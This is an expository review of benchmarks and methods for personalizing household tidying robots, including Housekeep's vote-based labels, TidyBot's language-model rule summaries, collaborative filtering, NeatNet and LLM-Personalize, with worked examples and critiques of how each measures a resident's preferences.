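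*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that majority votes and averages in language model training data suppress minority views. It cites evidence that disagreement among annotators often reflects real differences in preference, not noise. That fits Housekeep, where agreement was lowest for food and medicines and highest for sports equipment, tools and stationery. Even high agreement doesn't mean that an object has one proper place. Scissors, for example, are in the tool category but can belong in several rooms.

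Kappa also covers the easy judgements, such as whether a fork belongs in the bathroom. Agreement about implausible placements raises kappa but does little to help a robot choose between the cabinet and the fridge.

Housekeep filters out disagreement a second time when it creates its episodes. Kant and colleagues first remove every object that has no majority-correct receptacle in the home, either because the home lacks the right furniture or because the votes are split. If five annotators choose the cabinet for an object, five the fridge and four the counter, none of these places gets the required six votes. The robot will then never encounter it unless the object has a majority-correct place in another room. An object that everyone puts in the same place stays in whenever the home has that place.

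Without this rule, some episodes would be impossible to solve, and an oracle could not reach 1.00. The rule may remove few objects, because the homes have between 19 and 78 receptacles and an object needs only one place that the majority considers correct to stay in. But a resident's own preference matters most for any objects that the rule removes because of split votes.

The votes also determine the starting positions. Each episode has seven to ten objects. Three to five start in a place that most annotators called misplaced, and the rest start in a place that most called correct. No object starts somewhere that annotators were divided about, so an episode never begins with the kind of case a robot would often face in a real home, such as a charger on the sideboard that could be clutter or could be where its owner wants it.

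### The case for a vote

The main argument for Housekeep's design is that a robot needs some idea of where things go on its first day in a home, before it knows anything about the resident. Even after learning the resident's habits, it will encounter objects it has no information about, because people keep bringing new things home. Kant and colleagues argue that robots should be able to infer a sensible goal in these situations without anyone specifying it. Testing that ability requires a standard that doesn't depend on a particular resident, and a vote is a reasonable way to set it.

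Using majority opinion also made a large test possible. Kant and colleagues compare Housekeep, which covers 268 categories of object, with an earlier benchmark based on human preferences that had 75 annotators but only 12 categories. It would have been very hard to get one person, let alone 372, to say where all 268 kinds of object belong in 17 kinds of room. A vote lets many people contribute a small part each. *CLIPGraphs* (2023), a method for estimating which room an object belongs in, also starts with average preferences and lists tailoring the estimates to individual users as future work.

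An average norm works better for some objects than for others, and Li and colleagues show how a robot could take this into account. Their object-search robot mixes its two guesses about the room:

prediction = *α* × (prediction from the resident's personality) + (1 − *α*) × (prediction from the population).

The weight *α* depends on how fixed people say an object's place is, on a scale from 1 to 5. It is 1 for scores of 3.8 or less, 0 for scores of 4.3 or more, and falls linearly in between. The robot relies entirely on the population for a toothbrush and entirely on the personality-based prediction for a phone. A judge of tidying could use Housekeep's votes similarly, applying the majority's answer where nearly all annotators agree and withholding a verdict where they are split until it knows more about the resident.

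Soft Object Success preserves the difference between a receptacle with ten votes and one with six, which Object Success discards. The design's main weaknesses are the vote cut-off and the label "human preferences", which makes it easy to forget that the resulting preferences may not match any one person's.

### Later uses of the votes

Some researchers have since used the Housekeep data without the cut-off. Kim, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning*, needed simulated homes in which a robot would search for objects. To avoid choosing locations that might favour their own system, they added up the rankings of all ten annotators and drew each object's location at random from the result. The jam is then usually in the cabinet but sometimes in the fridge, which is more like what a robot would find if it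 visited many homes. This suits a search task well, because the robot only has to find the jam and nobody has to decide whether the fridge is the right place for it.

Others have used the data to study personalization, for which it is less suitable. Han, McInroe and colleagues (2024) trained and scored the "personalized" planner in *LLM-Personalize* on the pooled labels.

Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, note that Housekeep has no user-level labels, meaning no consistent record of what one person would choose across all the tasks. They therefore simulated a user who always wants the receptacle that the annotators chose most often. Their system, CLIPR, asks this user questions, records the answers as rules and then picks a receptacle for each object. It was right 47.8% of the time, compared with 28.0% for language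 models given no information about the user.

The experiment shows that a system can recover a fixed set of preferences from a short conversation. As Hyk and Saisubramanian say, it doesn't test whether the invented preferences resemble those of any real person. The user in the 28.0% result wants whatever was most popular with the annotators, so a model that knew the average norm well should have done well without asking anything. The models' poor performance suggests that a language model's idea of the usual place can differ a good deal from the annotators' favourite. A developer who replaces Housekeep's votes with a language model's judgement may therefore be changing the standard, even though both are average norms.

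## Rules inferred from one person's examples: TidyBot

TidyBot bases its standard on a few of the resident's own placements rather than a vote. Wu and colleagues published the system in 2023, with a text benchmark and trials on a real robot. Earlier personalized methods needed preference data from many people before they could predict a new person's preferences. TidyBot doesn't need that data because it uses what a language model has already learned about objects, such as which clothes people wear to the gym.

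### From four garments to a rule

In the paper's main example, a resident keeps a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt in the closet. The system handles this in two steps:

1. A program writes the examples as a few lines of Python code, with a list of objects, a list of receptacles and a pick-and-place command for each example. The language model then completes a comment that sums up the code: "Put light-colored clothes in the drawer and dark-colored clothes in the closet."
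2. A second prompt starts with this summary and lists some new objects and the receptacles. The model completes a pick-and-place command for each new object.

Wu and colleagues chose code because language models are trained on a lot of it and because a program can easily read the commands the model returns. The prompts begin with a few solved examples, the same for every resident, which show the model what kind of rule to look for. In one of them, yoga pants and Nike shorts go in the hamper, a wool sweater and black jeans go on the bed, and the summary sorts them into athletic clothes and other clothes.

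The table compares the placements that follow from the summary with those the model chose when it had no information about the resident.

| New garment | With the summary | With no preferences given |
|---|---|---|
| Black socks | Closet | Drawer |
| White shirt | Drawer | Closet |
| Navy socks | Closet | Drawer |
| Beige shirt | Drawer | Closet |

Without the summary, the model put socks in the drawer and shirts in the closet. These were sensible choices, but all four placements were wrong for this resident.

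The second prompt contains the summary but not the examples, so the system loses whatever the summary leaves out, including things the resident has told it. In the benchmark, it put only 91.8% of the objects from the examples in the right place. A robot could avoid these errors by keeping the examples and checking them first.

A real robot has camera images instead of object names, so it has to match each object to a category. Before the robot starts, the language model extracts the categories from the summary, here "light-colored clothing" and "dark-colored clothing". An overhead camera finds the nearest object on the floor, and the robot drives up to it and takes a close-up. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, then picks the category that best fits the close-up. The language model uses the summary to find the receptacle for that category. It also decides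 whether the robot should place or toss the object, using a second summary made from examples of how the resident wants things handled.

Limiting the classifier to the resident's categories makes classification much easier. It can label a navy sock as dark clothing without recognising it as a sock, and another resident's rules would give it different labels to choose from. However, CLIP always picks one of its labels, so it would classify a toy car on the floor of this bedroom as either light or dark clothing.

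### The benchmark

The benchmark has 96 scenarios, 24 each for living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each scenario has two to five receptacles. For each receptacle, the system sees where two example objects go and has to predict where two new objects go. That makes 672 examples and 672 new placements. Wu and colleagues calculate placement accuracy for each scenario and average it over the scenarios.

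Every object in the benchmark has exactly one correct receptacle. In the notation used earlier, *P*(*o*) always contains a single place, so the benchmark can't represent a resident who would accept either of two shelves.

The scenarios cover five ways of sorting things, and many scenarios combine more than one. The last column gives TidyBot's accuracy on new objects.

| Sorting criterion | Example of a rule | Scenarios | Accuracy |
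|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Clothes in one place, toys in another | 86 | 91.0% |
| Attribute | Plastic items in one place, metal items in another | 27 | 85.6% |
| Function | Winter clothes in one place, summer clothes in another | 24 | 93.9% |
| Subcategory | Shirts on the sofa, other clothes in the closet | 31 | 90.1% |
| Multiple categories | Books and toys together on the shelf | 17 | 93.5% |

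Sorting by attribute, as with the light and dark clothes, was the hardest. Ana's case is closest to the subcategory rules if she keeps her daily pills on the counter but the rest of her medicine in the cabinet.

The scenarios have far fewer receptacles than a home. Houses in Housekeep have between 19 and 78, so at two examples per receptacle, a resident would need to give between 38 and 156 examples. Real residents would probably skip many receptacles, and TidyBot's benchmark doesn't test this case because it provides examples for every receptacle.

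### Accuracy in 2023

These are the results for new objects. The language model was text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

| Method | Accuracy on new objects |
|---|---|
| Human-written summary | 97.5% |
| Language model's summary (TidyBot) | 91.2% |
| Most similar example, according to CLIP | 83.7% |
| Examples alone, no summary | 78.5% |
| Most similar example, according to RoBERTa | 77.8% |
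| Most similar example, according to WordNet | 67.5% |
| No preferences given | 45.6% |

The bottom row is the benchmark's measure of an average norm. Its score is less impressive than it looks, because the scenarios have only 3.5 receptacles on average, so random guessing would get between 29% and 35% right. A later section considers what the result implies for detectors.

The model did much worse with the examples alone than with a summary of them, which is surprising because the summary can't contain anything about the resident that the examples don't. Wu and colleagues compare this to the finding that language models do better when they write out intermediate steps before answering. In their garment case, the model given the four examples without a summary still put the black and navy socks in the drawer and the beige shirt in the closet, as it did with no examples at all. So a model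 can be given examples of a resident's preferences and still follow the average norm. Many newer models reason at length before answering by default, so the gap may well be smaller now.

Three of the methods put each new object with the example it most resembles. CLIP and RoBERTa compare the objects' names using what they learned from training data, while WordNet is a hand-built dictionary that arranges words in a tree. All three use the same notion of similarity for everyone, but residents differ in which similarities matter to them. One might put navy socks with white socks because both are socks, while another might put them with a black shirt because both are dark. WordNet was built mainly around categories, and its accuracy was only about 60% when the resident sorted by attribute or function.

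TidyBot's language model misplaced 8.8% of new objects when it used its own summaries, but only 2.5% when it used the human-written ones. Only the summaries differed, so roughly seven in ten of TidyBot's errors came from writing worse summaries than a person would have written.

As in Housekeep, errors add up over a room. A scenario has seven new objects on average, so if errors were independent, the system would place every object correctly in about half of the scenarios (0.912⁷ ≈ 0.52). The true share is probably higher, because one bad summary can cause several misplacements, so errors cluster in fewer scenarios.

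### How summaries fail

The most common failure Wu and colleagues describe is a summary that merely lists the example objects. "Put the yellow shirt and the white socks in the drawer" is correct, but it gives little guidance about a beige shirt. Older models did this more often, so their accuracy dropped more on new objects. Accuracy with text-davinci-002 was 84.1% on the examples and 75.7% on new objects, compared with 91.8% and 91.2% with text-davinci-003. The small gap for text-davinci-003 suggests that lists no longer reduced accuracy much, even if they were still the most frequent kind of bad summary.

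The model can also fail by merging receptacles. If the resident keeps socks in the top drawer and T-shirts in the bottom drawer, the model may summarize this as "clothes go in the drawers". It then has to guess which drawer to use, even for the objects in the examples. A judge could easily overlook this error because the room looks tidy and every garment is in a drawer, even if the socks are in the wrong one.

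A third problem remains even if the summary fits every example. *APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) points out that several preferences can often explain the same behaviour, so a robot that picks one at random will fail in new situations. For example, the four garments fit the rule about light and dark clothes, but they also fit "put socks and yellow shirts in the drawer and other shirts in the closet". Black socks would go in the closet under the first rule and in the drawer under the second. The examples include no dark socks, so they don't show which rule the resident follows.

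The language model chooses the first because it is shorter and sounds more like a rule a person would follow. That is usually a good guess, but it means general knowledge about people still influences the result by determining which of the possible rules the model attributes to the resident. Wang and colleagues have their robot ask the resident a question in such cases, which a later section discusses.

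### Reruns with newer models

The 2023 figures are for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI has deprecated, according to a notice reproduced in Durner's *OpenAI's GPT 3.5 Instruct Model Announcement*. OpenAI's *gpt 3.5 turbo instruct* lists the replacement named in that notice as deprecated too, so repeating the original experiment exactly isn't practical.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-enhanced Scene Graph Learning for Household Rearrangement*, tested a different method on the benchmark using GPT-4V, a later OpenAI model that also takes images. The method infers each receptacle's purpose from the things already in it, and it treated the resident's examples as ordinary contents of the room. It reached 91.4%, less than one percentage point above TidyBot's 90.7%. (TidyBot's figure is slightly lower than in the original paper because Li, Yu and colleagues averaged over the sorting criteria,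 weighting each by its number of objects.) The new method did better on attributes, with 88.8% compared with 85.6%, and slightly worse on subcategories. Both the model and the method changed, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025), in *From Templates to Natural Language*, mainly tested whether open-weight models, which anyone can download, could follow human-written instructions for building patterns from shapes on a grid after training on template-generated ones. They also tried the models on TidyBot's benchmark, which was not part of the training. They gave the models the human-written summaries, so their results cover only the second step and should be compared with the 97.5%, not the 91.2%. The best model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, got 82% on new objects before the training and 95% after it.

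Several other models scored zero, including two from the newer Qwen3 series. The likely cause is the format of their answers. In the grid task, the Qwen3 models broke the formatting rules almost every time before the extra training. Poor judgement can't explain the zeros, since even random guessing would place about three objects in ten correctly.

Neither study used a model from 2026. Current models would probably write better summaries than text-davinci-003 did, but human-written summaries scored only about six points higher than that model's, so the benchmark is too easy to show much difference between strong models.

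### Forty people judging for someone else

Wu and colleagues also asked 40 people from their own institutions to compare TidyBot's placements with those of the CLIP similarity method, the strongest alternative. For each scenario, participants saw the example placements and where each method put the new objects, without knowing which method was which. They chose the option that better matched the preferences in the examples, or called the two equal. Ten people judged each scenario, giving 960 judgements.

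TidyBot won 46.9% of the judgements, the CLIP method won 19.1%, and 34.1% were ties. Some ties were automatic because the two methods had produced identical placements. TidyBot's lead was largest for sorting by function, at 60.0% to 11.2%. In those cases, the CLIP method tended to sort by category instead, and so put dress pants with sweatpants.

The study also checked the benchmark's ground truth against participants' preferences. In each scenario, one method's placements were usually closer to the ground truth than the other's, and participants chose the closer one 82.2% of the time. Counting ties as agreement raises the figure to 95.4%, so participants preferred the option further from the ground truth in only about 5% of judgements.

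This is good evidence that the benchmark's answers follow from its examples. But the participants were judging on behalf of a person they knew only from a few placements. They didn't have to live with the result, and they weren't asked about their own preferences. They did the same task as the language model and mostly reached the intended answers. A resident might have objected to the same placements for a reason that the examples didn't reveal.

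The 82.2% measures how often people picked the better of two whole sets of placements. The better set could still contain mistakes, so the figure is not an accuracy rate for individual placements.

### The robot trials

Wu and colleagues used a one-armed wheeled robot for the physical trials. They set up eight scenarios with ten objects each and ran each three times, for a total of 240 objects to put away. The robot put 85.0% of them in the correct receptacle and took 15 to 20 seconds per object. The preferences again came as written examples, and the robot already had the receptacles' locations.

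The reported success rates make it possible to follow the objects through the system:

| Stage | Success rate | Objects left of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead camera finds the object | 92.5% | 222 |
| CLIP picks the right category | 95.5% | 212 |
| Language model picks the receptacle and action | 100% | 212 |
| Robot carries out the action | 96.2% | 204 |

Multiplying the rates gives the overall result:

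0.925 × 0.955 × 1.00 × 0.962 ≈ 0.85.

The paper gives the 96.2% as a share of all the objects the camera found, but the numbers fit only if it is a share of the 212 that CLIP also classified correctly. Of the 36 objects that the robot failed to put away correctly, the camera missed 18, CLIP misclassified 10, and the robot mishandled 8, so the choice of receptacle caused none of the failures.

The language model had an easier task on the robot than on the benchmark, so the 100% on the robot, compared with 91.2% on the benchmark, doesn't show that the robot inferred preferences perfectly. On the robot, the model chooses a receptacle for a category, not for an object, and the category comes straight from the summary. If the summary puts clothes on the sofa and the label is "clothing", the model only has to look up the answer. CLIP handles the harder question of which category a new object belongs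 to, and its errors count as perception errors. The rules in the trials were also simple. Wu and colleagues' project page lists several, such as tools on the right shelf, wooden blocks on the middle shelf and fruit on the left shelf. In another scenario, the robot sorted light and dark laundry into two baskets.

CLIP did well largely because it had so few labels to choose from. When Wu and colleagues ran the 222 close-ups through it again with longer lists of labels, its accuracy fell from 95.5% with the categories from the summary to 70.7% with the names of the ten objects in the scenario and 52.3% with the names of all the objects in the trials. These figures somewhat exaggerate the advantage of the shorter list, because a robot that mistakes an apple for an orange will still put it with the fruit. When CLIP failed, it usually labelled something in the background instead of the object.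 It also had trouble with phrases such as "white socks", which could match almost anything white, and this is a problem for a resident who sorts by colour.

The trials did not include a success detector. TidyBot's rules could be useful to one, because they are written in plain language and supply what the instruction "tidy the room" leaves out. A vision-language model given the rule that dark clothes belong in the closet could check whether they are there, and the resident could read the rule and correct it. But if the detector used the same rules as the robot, it would repeat any mistakes in them. Suppose the resident separates socks from shirts, but the inferred rule is to separate light clothes from dark. The robot would put the black socks in the closet, and the detector would report success. To catch this error, the detector would need separate information about the resident, such as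 the original examples or the resident's reaction.

### Written rules and real habits

The high scores partly reflect how easy the benchmark's preferences are to summarize. The human-written summaries reached 97.5%, so a single sentence can describe almost everything these imaginary residents want. Few real kitchens can be described so simply. In the study by Fashae and colleagues, participant P16 kept potatoes, shopping bags and surface cleaner in the lower cabinet. No obvious category covers all three, so a summary would have to list them, which is the failure that generalizes worst to new objects. Onions, for example, might go in the same cabinet because they are like potatoes, or in the bowl with the apples because they are fresh food.

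In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) compared two invented people with five real ones. The invented people organized a fridge by rules like those in TidyBot's benchmark, such as putting soda cans and eggs on the top door shelf and produce on the middle shelf. The real people had each arranged a similar fridge several times. They were less consistent from one arrangement to the next than the invented people, and the similarity between people also varied more.

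Some of this inconsistency is probably carelessness, but Ramachandruni and Chernova attribute much of it to flexible preferences. In their example, someone keeps the peanut butter on different shelves at different times but likes it best next to the bread. A rule that peanut butter goes on the bottom shelf would be right only some of the time. A rule that it goes next to the bread would be better, but TidyBot's summaries assign objects to receptacles, not to places beside other objects.

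They also tested a version of TidyBot with GPT-4, which wrote its rules from one randomly chosen arrangement per person. It put 44% of objects where the person had put them, while the best method in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) reached 61% on the same benchmark. The 44% isn't directly comparable with the 91.2%, since the environments and the examples differ. Ramachandruni and Chernova attribute the 44% result to summaries that fit a single arrangement too closely. For example, if the peanut butter happened to be on the top shelf in that arrangement, GPT-4 would make that a rule.

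## Predicting one person's placements from other people's

TidyBot learns a resident's preferences only from that resident, so it has to use a few examples to infer where everything else goes. A robot could also find people who organize things the way the resident does and use their choices for objects the resident hasn't placed yet. This approach falls between an average norm and a standard built from one person alone, because it uses data from many people but tailors its predictions to each resident.

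The technique is called collaborative filtering. Robohub's *Watch this service robot predict your organizing preferences* (2016) compares it with recommendations on Amazon or Netflix, which use a customer's earlier purchases and other customers' habits to predict what that customer will buy. For a tidying robot, the things the resident has already put away take the place of earlier purchases.

### Rating pairs of objects

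*Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects* describes a tidying system that Nichola Abdo and colleagues at the universities of Freiburg and Bonn built on this idea. According to Robohub, they asked over 1,200 people in an online survey whether they would put two kinds of object, such as sugar and pepper, in the same container. Because the questions were about which objects go together rather than where each one goes, the system can combine answers from people with very different kitchens.

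Each answer becomes a rating between 0 (keep the two apart) and 1 (keep them together). The ratings fill a table with one row for each pair of objects and one column for each person. Most of the table stays empty, because 100 kinds of object make 4,950 pairs and nobody will answer that many questions. The system predicts the missing rating of pair *i* by person *j* with the formula

*r̂*(*i*, *j*) = *μ* + *b*(*i*) + *d*(*j*) + *s*(*i*) · *t*(*j*).

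- *μ* is the average rating.
- *b*(*i*) is higher for pairs that most people keep together.
- *d*(*j*) is higher for people who like to keep a lot of things together.
- *t*(*j*) is a short list of numbers that describes person *j*'s style, and *s*(*i*) is an equally short list that describes how pair *i* depends on style. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results.

A program searches for the *b*, *d*, *s* and *t* values that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and known ratings, plus a penalty. The penalty is a constant *λ* times the sum of the squares of all these values, and it keeps them from fitting a few ratings too closely. The program isn't given a list of styles, so the numbers in *t* have no labels.

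Suppose Carla shelves food by type, with grains in one place and jars and bottles in another, while Dev shelves it by meal. Ana has answered two of three questions:

| Pair | Carla | Dev | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oats and rice | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oats and honey | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rice and soy sauce | 0 | 1 | ? |

Averaging the other two people's answers to the third question gives 0.5, which is no help. But one style number per person is enough to reproduce all eight known ratings. Let *μ* = 0.5, and let every *b* and *d* be zero. Let *t* be −1 for Carla and 1 for Dev and Ana, and let *s* be −0.5 for oats and rice and 0.5 for the other two pairs. Carla's rating for oats and rice is then 0.5 + (−0.5)(−1) = 1, as in the table, and Ana's missing rating is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. So Ana probably wants the rice with the soy sauce. (The penalty would pull a real estimate back a little towards 0.5.)

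Carla's answers are as useful as Dev's for predicting where Ana wants things. Carla disagrees with Ana about everything, and reliable disagreement is as informative as agreement.

### From pairs to shelves

Pairwise ratings can contradict each other. A resident may want honey with the oats and oats with the rice, but not honey with the rice. The system therefore needs another step to assign objects to shelves. It treats the objects as points in a network and each rating as the strength of the link between two points. It then uses spectral clustering, a standard method for dividing networks, to form groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. Each group gets a container, and the system takes the number of containers into account. With two shelves and low ratings for all her other pairs, Ana would get oats and honey on one shelf and rice and soy sauce on the other.

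The ratings alone don't determine which shelf each group goes on. If the kitchen already has some order, the robot can put the honey wherever the oats are, but in an empty kitchen it can't tell from the ratings whether breakfast foods go at the top or the bottom. A success detector that had only these ratings could check whether Ana's honey is with her oats, but not whether both are on a shelf she can reach.

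People also bring home things that the survey never covered. For these, the system uses the product categories of online shops. In Robohub's example, it learns to put cake mix with flour because shops tend to list both under baking. In simplified form, it predicts a rating for the new object by averaging the resident's own ratings for similar objects, with more weight on the closest ones. Suppose cake mix gets a weight of 0.8 for its similarity to flour and 0.2 for its similarity to pasta, and the resident keeps flour with sugar (a rating of 1) but pasta away from it (a rating of 0). The predicted rating for cake mix and sugar is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. A resident who keeps flour away from sugar would get a lower prediction. The weights come from the shops, though, so they are the same for everyone, and that part of the prediction still reflects an average norm.

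Fashae and colleagues object that this approach assumes a fixed scheme of organization and captures statistical regularities without explaining them. The lack of explanation matters because a resident can't check or correct a style number of −1 the way they could one of TidyBot's written rules.

### Inferring preferences from a tidy room

NeatNet, the system in *My House, My Rules* (Kapelyukh and Johns, 2021), infers a resident's preferences from how they have arranged a scene, without asking them questions. It also works on a finer scale than choosing receptacles, predicting coordinates such as how far to the left of the plate the fork should be.

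NeatNet has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

1. The encoder represents the scene as a graph in which every object is a node linked to every other. Each node starts with numbers for what the object is and where it is.
2. A graph neural network, a type of network that can handle any number of objects, updates each node with a weighted mix of information from the others. It learns the weights, and so learns which relations between objects matter.
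3. The encoder adds up the nodes and compresses the result into a short preference vector *u*. If the resident has arranged several scenes, it averages the vectors.
4. The decoder takes *u* and a list of objects, which may be different from the first list, and outputs a position for each.

During training, the decoder has to reconstruct each person's arrangement from that person's *u*. Training minimizes

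‖predicted positions − actual positions‖² + *β* × (distance of *u*'s distribution from a standard bell curve centred on zero).

The second term keeps the vectors of different people close together, so there are few gaps between them. Because *u* is so short, it has to capture traits that affect many objects at once rather than the position of every fork and cup. When Kapelyukh and Johns limited *u* to two numbers and plotted it for a batch of people, the dining-table vectors of left-handed and right-handed people formed separate clusters.

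NeatNet represents objects with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words that appear in similar contexts. It can therefore place a laptop even if no laptop appeared in its training data, based on how the resident arranged the computer, monitor, keyboard and mouse.

### How residents rated NeatNet

Seventy-five people followed a link on social media and each spent about five minutes arranging scenes in a 3D simulator. The scenes were a dining table, an office desk and two abstract scenes, in which people sorted coloured shapes into two lines, either by colour or by shape. Kapelyukh and Johns trained NeatNet on data from 67 of them. The other eight scored its arrangements from 0 (completely untidy) to 10 (perfectly tidy) according to their own preferences. The study is unusually relevant to success detection because the scores come from the people whose preferences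 are at issue.

In the first test, NeatNet saw a person's arrangement of a scene and had to reproduce it from the preference vector. These are the average scores for the two realistic scenes:

| Method | Dining table | Office desk |
|---|---|---|
| Mean position of each object among the training users | 2.34 | 2.22 |
| NeatNet with a blank preference vector | 2.58 | 3.70 |
| Most likely arrangement, based on the training users | 6.98 | 7.82 |
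| Copy of the person's own example | 8.60 | 9.18 |
| NeatNet | 9.12 | 8.90 |

The first and third methods both use an average norm, but their scores are far apart. If some people put the cup on the left and others on the right, the first method's mean position is in the middle, where perhaps nobody wants it. The third method finds the most likely arrangement, so it produces a table that somebody might set. Even so, all eight people ranked NeatNet's arrangements above the third method's.

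People sometimes preferred NeatNet's version to their own. Kapelyukh and Johns attribute this to small mistakes in individual examples, such as a crooked fork, which the system corrects using what it has learned from other people. The differences between these two rows are small for a group of eight, and at the office desk the copy did better. But the explanation is plausible, and it implies that a detector shouldn't assume a resident wants every detail of their past arrangement.

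This first test is fairly easy, because NeatNet has already seen the answer. It had to predict more in the others. When Kapelyukh and Johns hid one object on the dining table, NeatNet missed its true position by the following distances:

| Hidden object | NeatNet | Mean position among the training users |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 5.7 cm | 11.4 cm |
| Fork | 1.2 cm | 15.1 cm |
| Knife | 1.4 cm | 13.5 cm |
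| Plate | 2.0 cm | 1.6 cm |

Other people's average was a slightly better predictor for the plate, presumably because nearly everyone puts it in the same place, like the toothbrushes in the study by Li and colleagues.

In the last test, NeatNet was given a person's arrangement of one abstract scene and had to arrange the other. Its arrangements scored 9.65 on average, while copying the arrangement of a randomly chosen training user scored 5.88. The lower score gives some idea of how a resident might rate a room that someone else would find perfectly tidy.

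The scores are impressive, but the people in these scenes mostly differed in one or two clear ways, namely whether they grouped objects by colour or shape and whether they were left- or right-handed. A short vector captures such divisions easily. Kitchens are more complicated, as the study by Fashae and colleagues shows. Kapelyukh and Johns compared NeatNet with simple methods they had set up themselves, rather than with earlier systems such as the one by Abdo and colleagues.

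### LLM-Personalize and its pooled household

For LLM-Personalize, Han and colleagues train a language-model planner further, so that household preferences become part of the model. The planner, based on GPT-3.5-turbo, receives a description of the rooms, furniture and objects that the robot has found so far, and writes a list of actions such as picking up a pan and placing it on a counter. Training has two phases:

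1. In imitation learning, a program that knows the correct receptacles demonstrates how to explore the house and put objects away one at a time. The planner learns to produce the same plans.
2. In self-training, the planner tries further tasks. A plan earns +1 for putting an object in a correct receptacle and −1 for picking up an object that was already in one. Han and colleagues keep the plans with a positive reward, train the model on them and repeat the process.

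The method treats Housekeep's majority labels as the correct receptacles, which pools everyone's choices. It doesn't use any resident's own preferences or match a resident with similar people. It could never learn that two households with the same furniture want their mugs in different places, because both would have the same labels.

In principle, Han and colleagues could apply the same training to one household's preferences, but it would take a lot of feedback. They used 20 training tasks per home and ran each five times, for 100 episodes per round of self-training. At five placements per episode, a resident would have to judge 500 placements in each round, though many would be repeats.

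The score is

success rate = (number correct at the end − number correct at the start) / number misplaced at the start.

In one of the paper's examples, the robot starts with two objects in correct places and five in wrong ones, and ends with six correct. Its success rate is (6 − 2)/5 = 80%. If it had moved only the two correct objects, both to wrong places, it would have scored −40%. Housekeep's Object Success doesn't subtract the objects that were correct at the start, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

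Han and colleagues tested the planner in four simulated homes, with five new tasks in each:

| Stage of training | Home 1 | Home 2 | Home 3 | Home 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.6% | −9.8% | −4.0% | −30.2% |
| Imitation learning | 17.6% | 12.6% | 24.3% | 25.7% |
| One round of self-training | 25.8% | 21.7% | 41.4% | 10.2% |
| Two rounds of self-training | 29.6% | 25.2% | 43.3% | 20.4% |

The average rose from about −12% to 30%. That is a large gain, but the starting point was very low. A robot that did nothing would have scored 0 and beaten the untrained planner in every home. Part of the improvement also has nothing to do with preferences. The untrained planner often wrote plans that the robot couldn't carry out, for example because they contained incomplete object names, and imitation learning fixed much of this. Self-training is better evidence that the planner learned where things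 go, because its plans were already mostly executable by then. It helped in three homes and hurt in the fourth. (The paper's text attributes the drop to overfitting but places it in the third home, which doesn't match the results table.)

So the study is evidence that a language model can learn a fixed set of placement preferences through training, but not that it can adapt to a particular person.

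### A resident with no data

Collaborative filtering can't personalize its predictions for a resident who has just bought the robot. In Abdo's formula, if person *j* has given no ratings, *d*(*j*) and *t*(*j*) affect only the penalty, which is smallest when both are zero. The prediction becomes *μ* + *b*(*i*), an average norm that is the same for every new resident.

NeatNet has the same problem. Its user vectors cluster around zero, so the zero vector is the natural choice for an unknown resident. With that vector, NeatNet scored 2.58 for the dining table and 3.70 for the desk, less than half the scores of the method that looked for the most likely arrangement. So a robot would do better to start with a method designed for the typical person and switch to a personalized one once it has seen how the resident arranges things.

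In the tests, NeatNet could make that switch from one tidy scene, but those scenes were deliberately made tidy, and a real home also contains clutter.

Li and colleagues try to predict placements from the ten-question personality test mentioned earlier, which a resident can complete before the robot has observed anything. To get enough training data, they used a language model to generate two weeks of object movements for each of 16 personality profiles in five simulated homes. In these synthetic data, a predictor given the resident's personality chose the correct room 66.4% of the time, compared with 57.6% when guessing from the population's most frequent rooms. For objects with the least fixed places, the figures were 61.0% and 47.8%.

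These gains are partly circular, because the language model used the personality profiles to generate the movements, and a predictor that also has the profiles is bound to do better. Real people's habits may not follow their personalities in the same way. Li and colleagues also compared predictions with the rooms that participants had reported. Predictions from each person's exact scores were right 61.1% of the time, and those from the nearest of the 16 profiles were right 60.2%. That difference is small, and the test didn't include predictions based on the population's most frequent rooms. The blind comparisons described earlier also favoured the population's answer, so a personality test looks like a weak substitute for seeing even one of the resident's shelves.

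### A resident unlike anyone in the data

Having data about the resident doesn't help much if nobody else organizes things in a similar way. Suppose a resident keeps honey with the cold medicine, and everyone in the survey would keep them apart. Then *b*(*i*) is very low for this pair. Because people's styles make no difference to its rating, *s*(*i*) is close to zero, and so is the product *s*(*i*) · *t*(*j*), whatever the resident's style. The system will keep predicting that the honey and the medicine belong apart, however many questions the resident answers, unless one of them is about that pair.

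Such habits may not be rare. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* argues that people share some patterns, but that quirks which defy common sense are common. Its examples include a resident who places things according to how visible they are, much as Ana does with her pills.

More data would help somewhat, because a sample of 1,200 people is more likely than NeatNet's sample of 67 to include someone who keeps honey with medicine. But people can have the same habit for different reasons. If one resident takes honey for a sore throat and another ran out of space in the pantry, the first resident's placements are a poor basis for predicting the second's.

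A prediction like this is dangerous for a success detector because it looks personal. The system has used the resident's answers to find similar people and calculate a rating for this particular resident. The detector would still report a false failure for the honey, and it might do so with more confidence than a detector based only on what most people do.

### Homes with different furniture

Abdo's ratings are for pairs of objects, and the only information the method uses about the furniture is the number of containers. A resident who shelves food by meal might give high ratings to every pairing of oats, honey and milk, and the clustering step would then put all three together. That would perhaps work in a fridge, but in a cupboard the milk would spoil.

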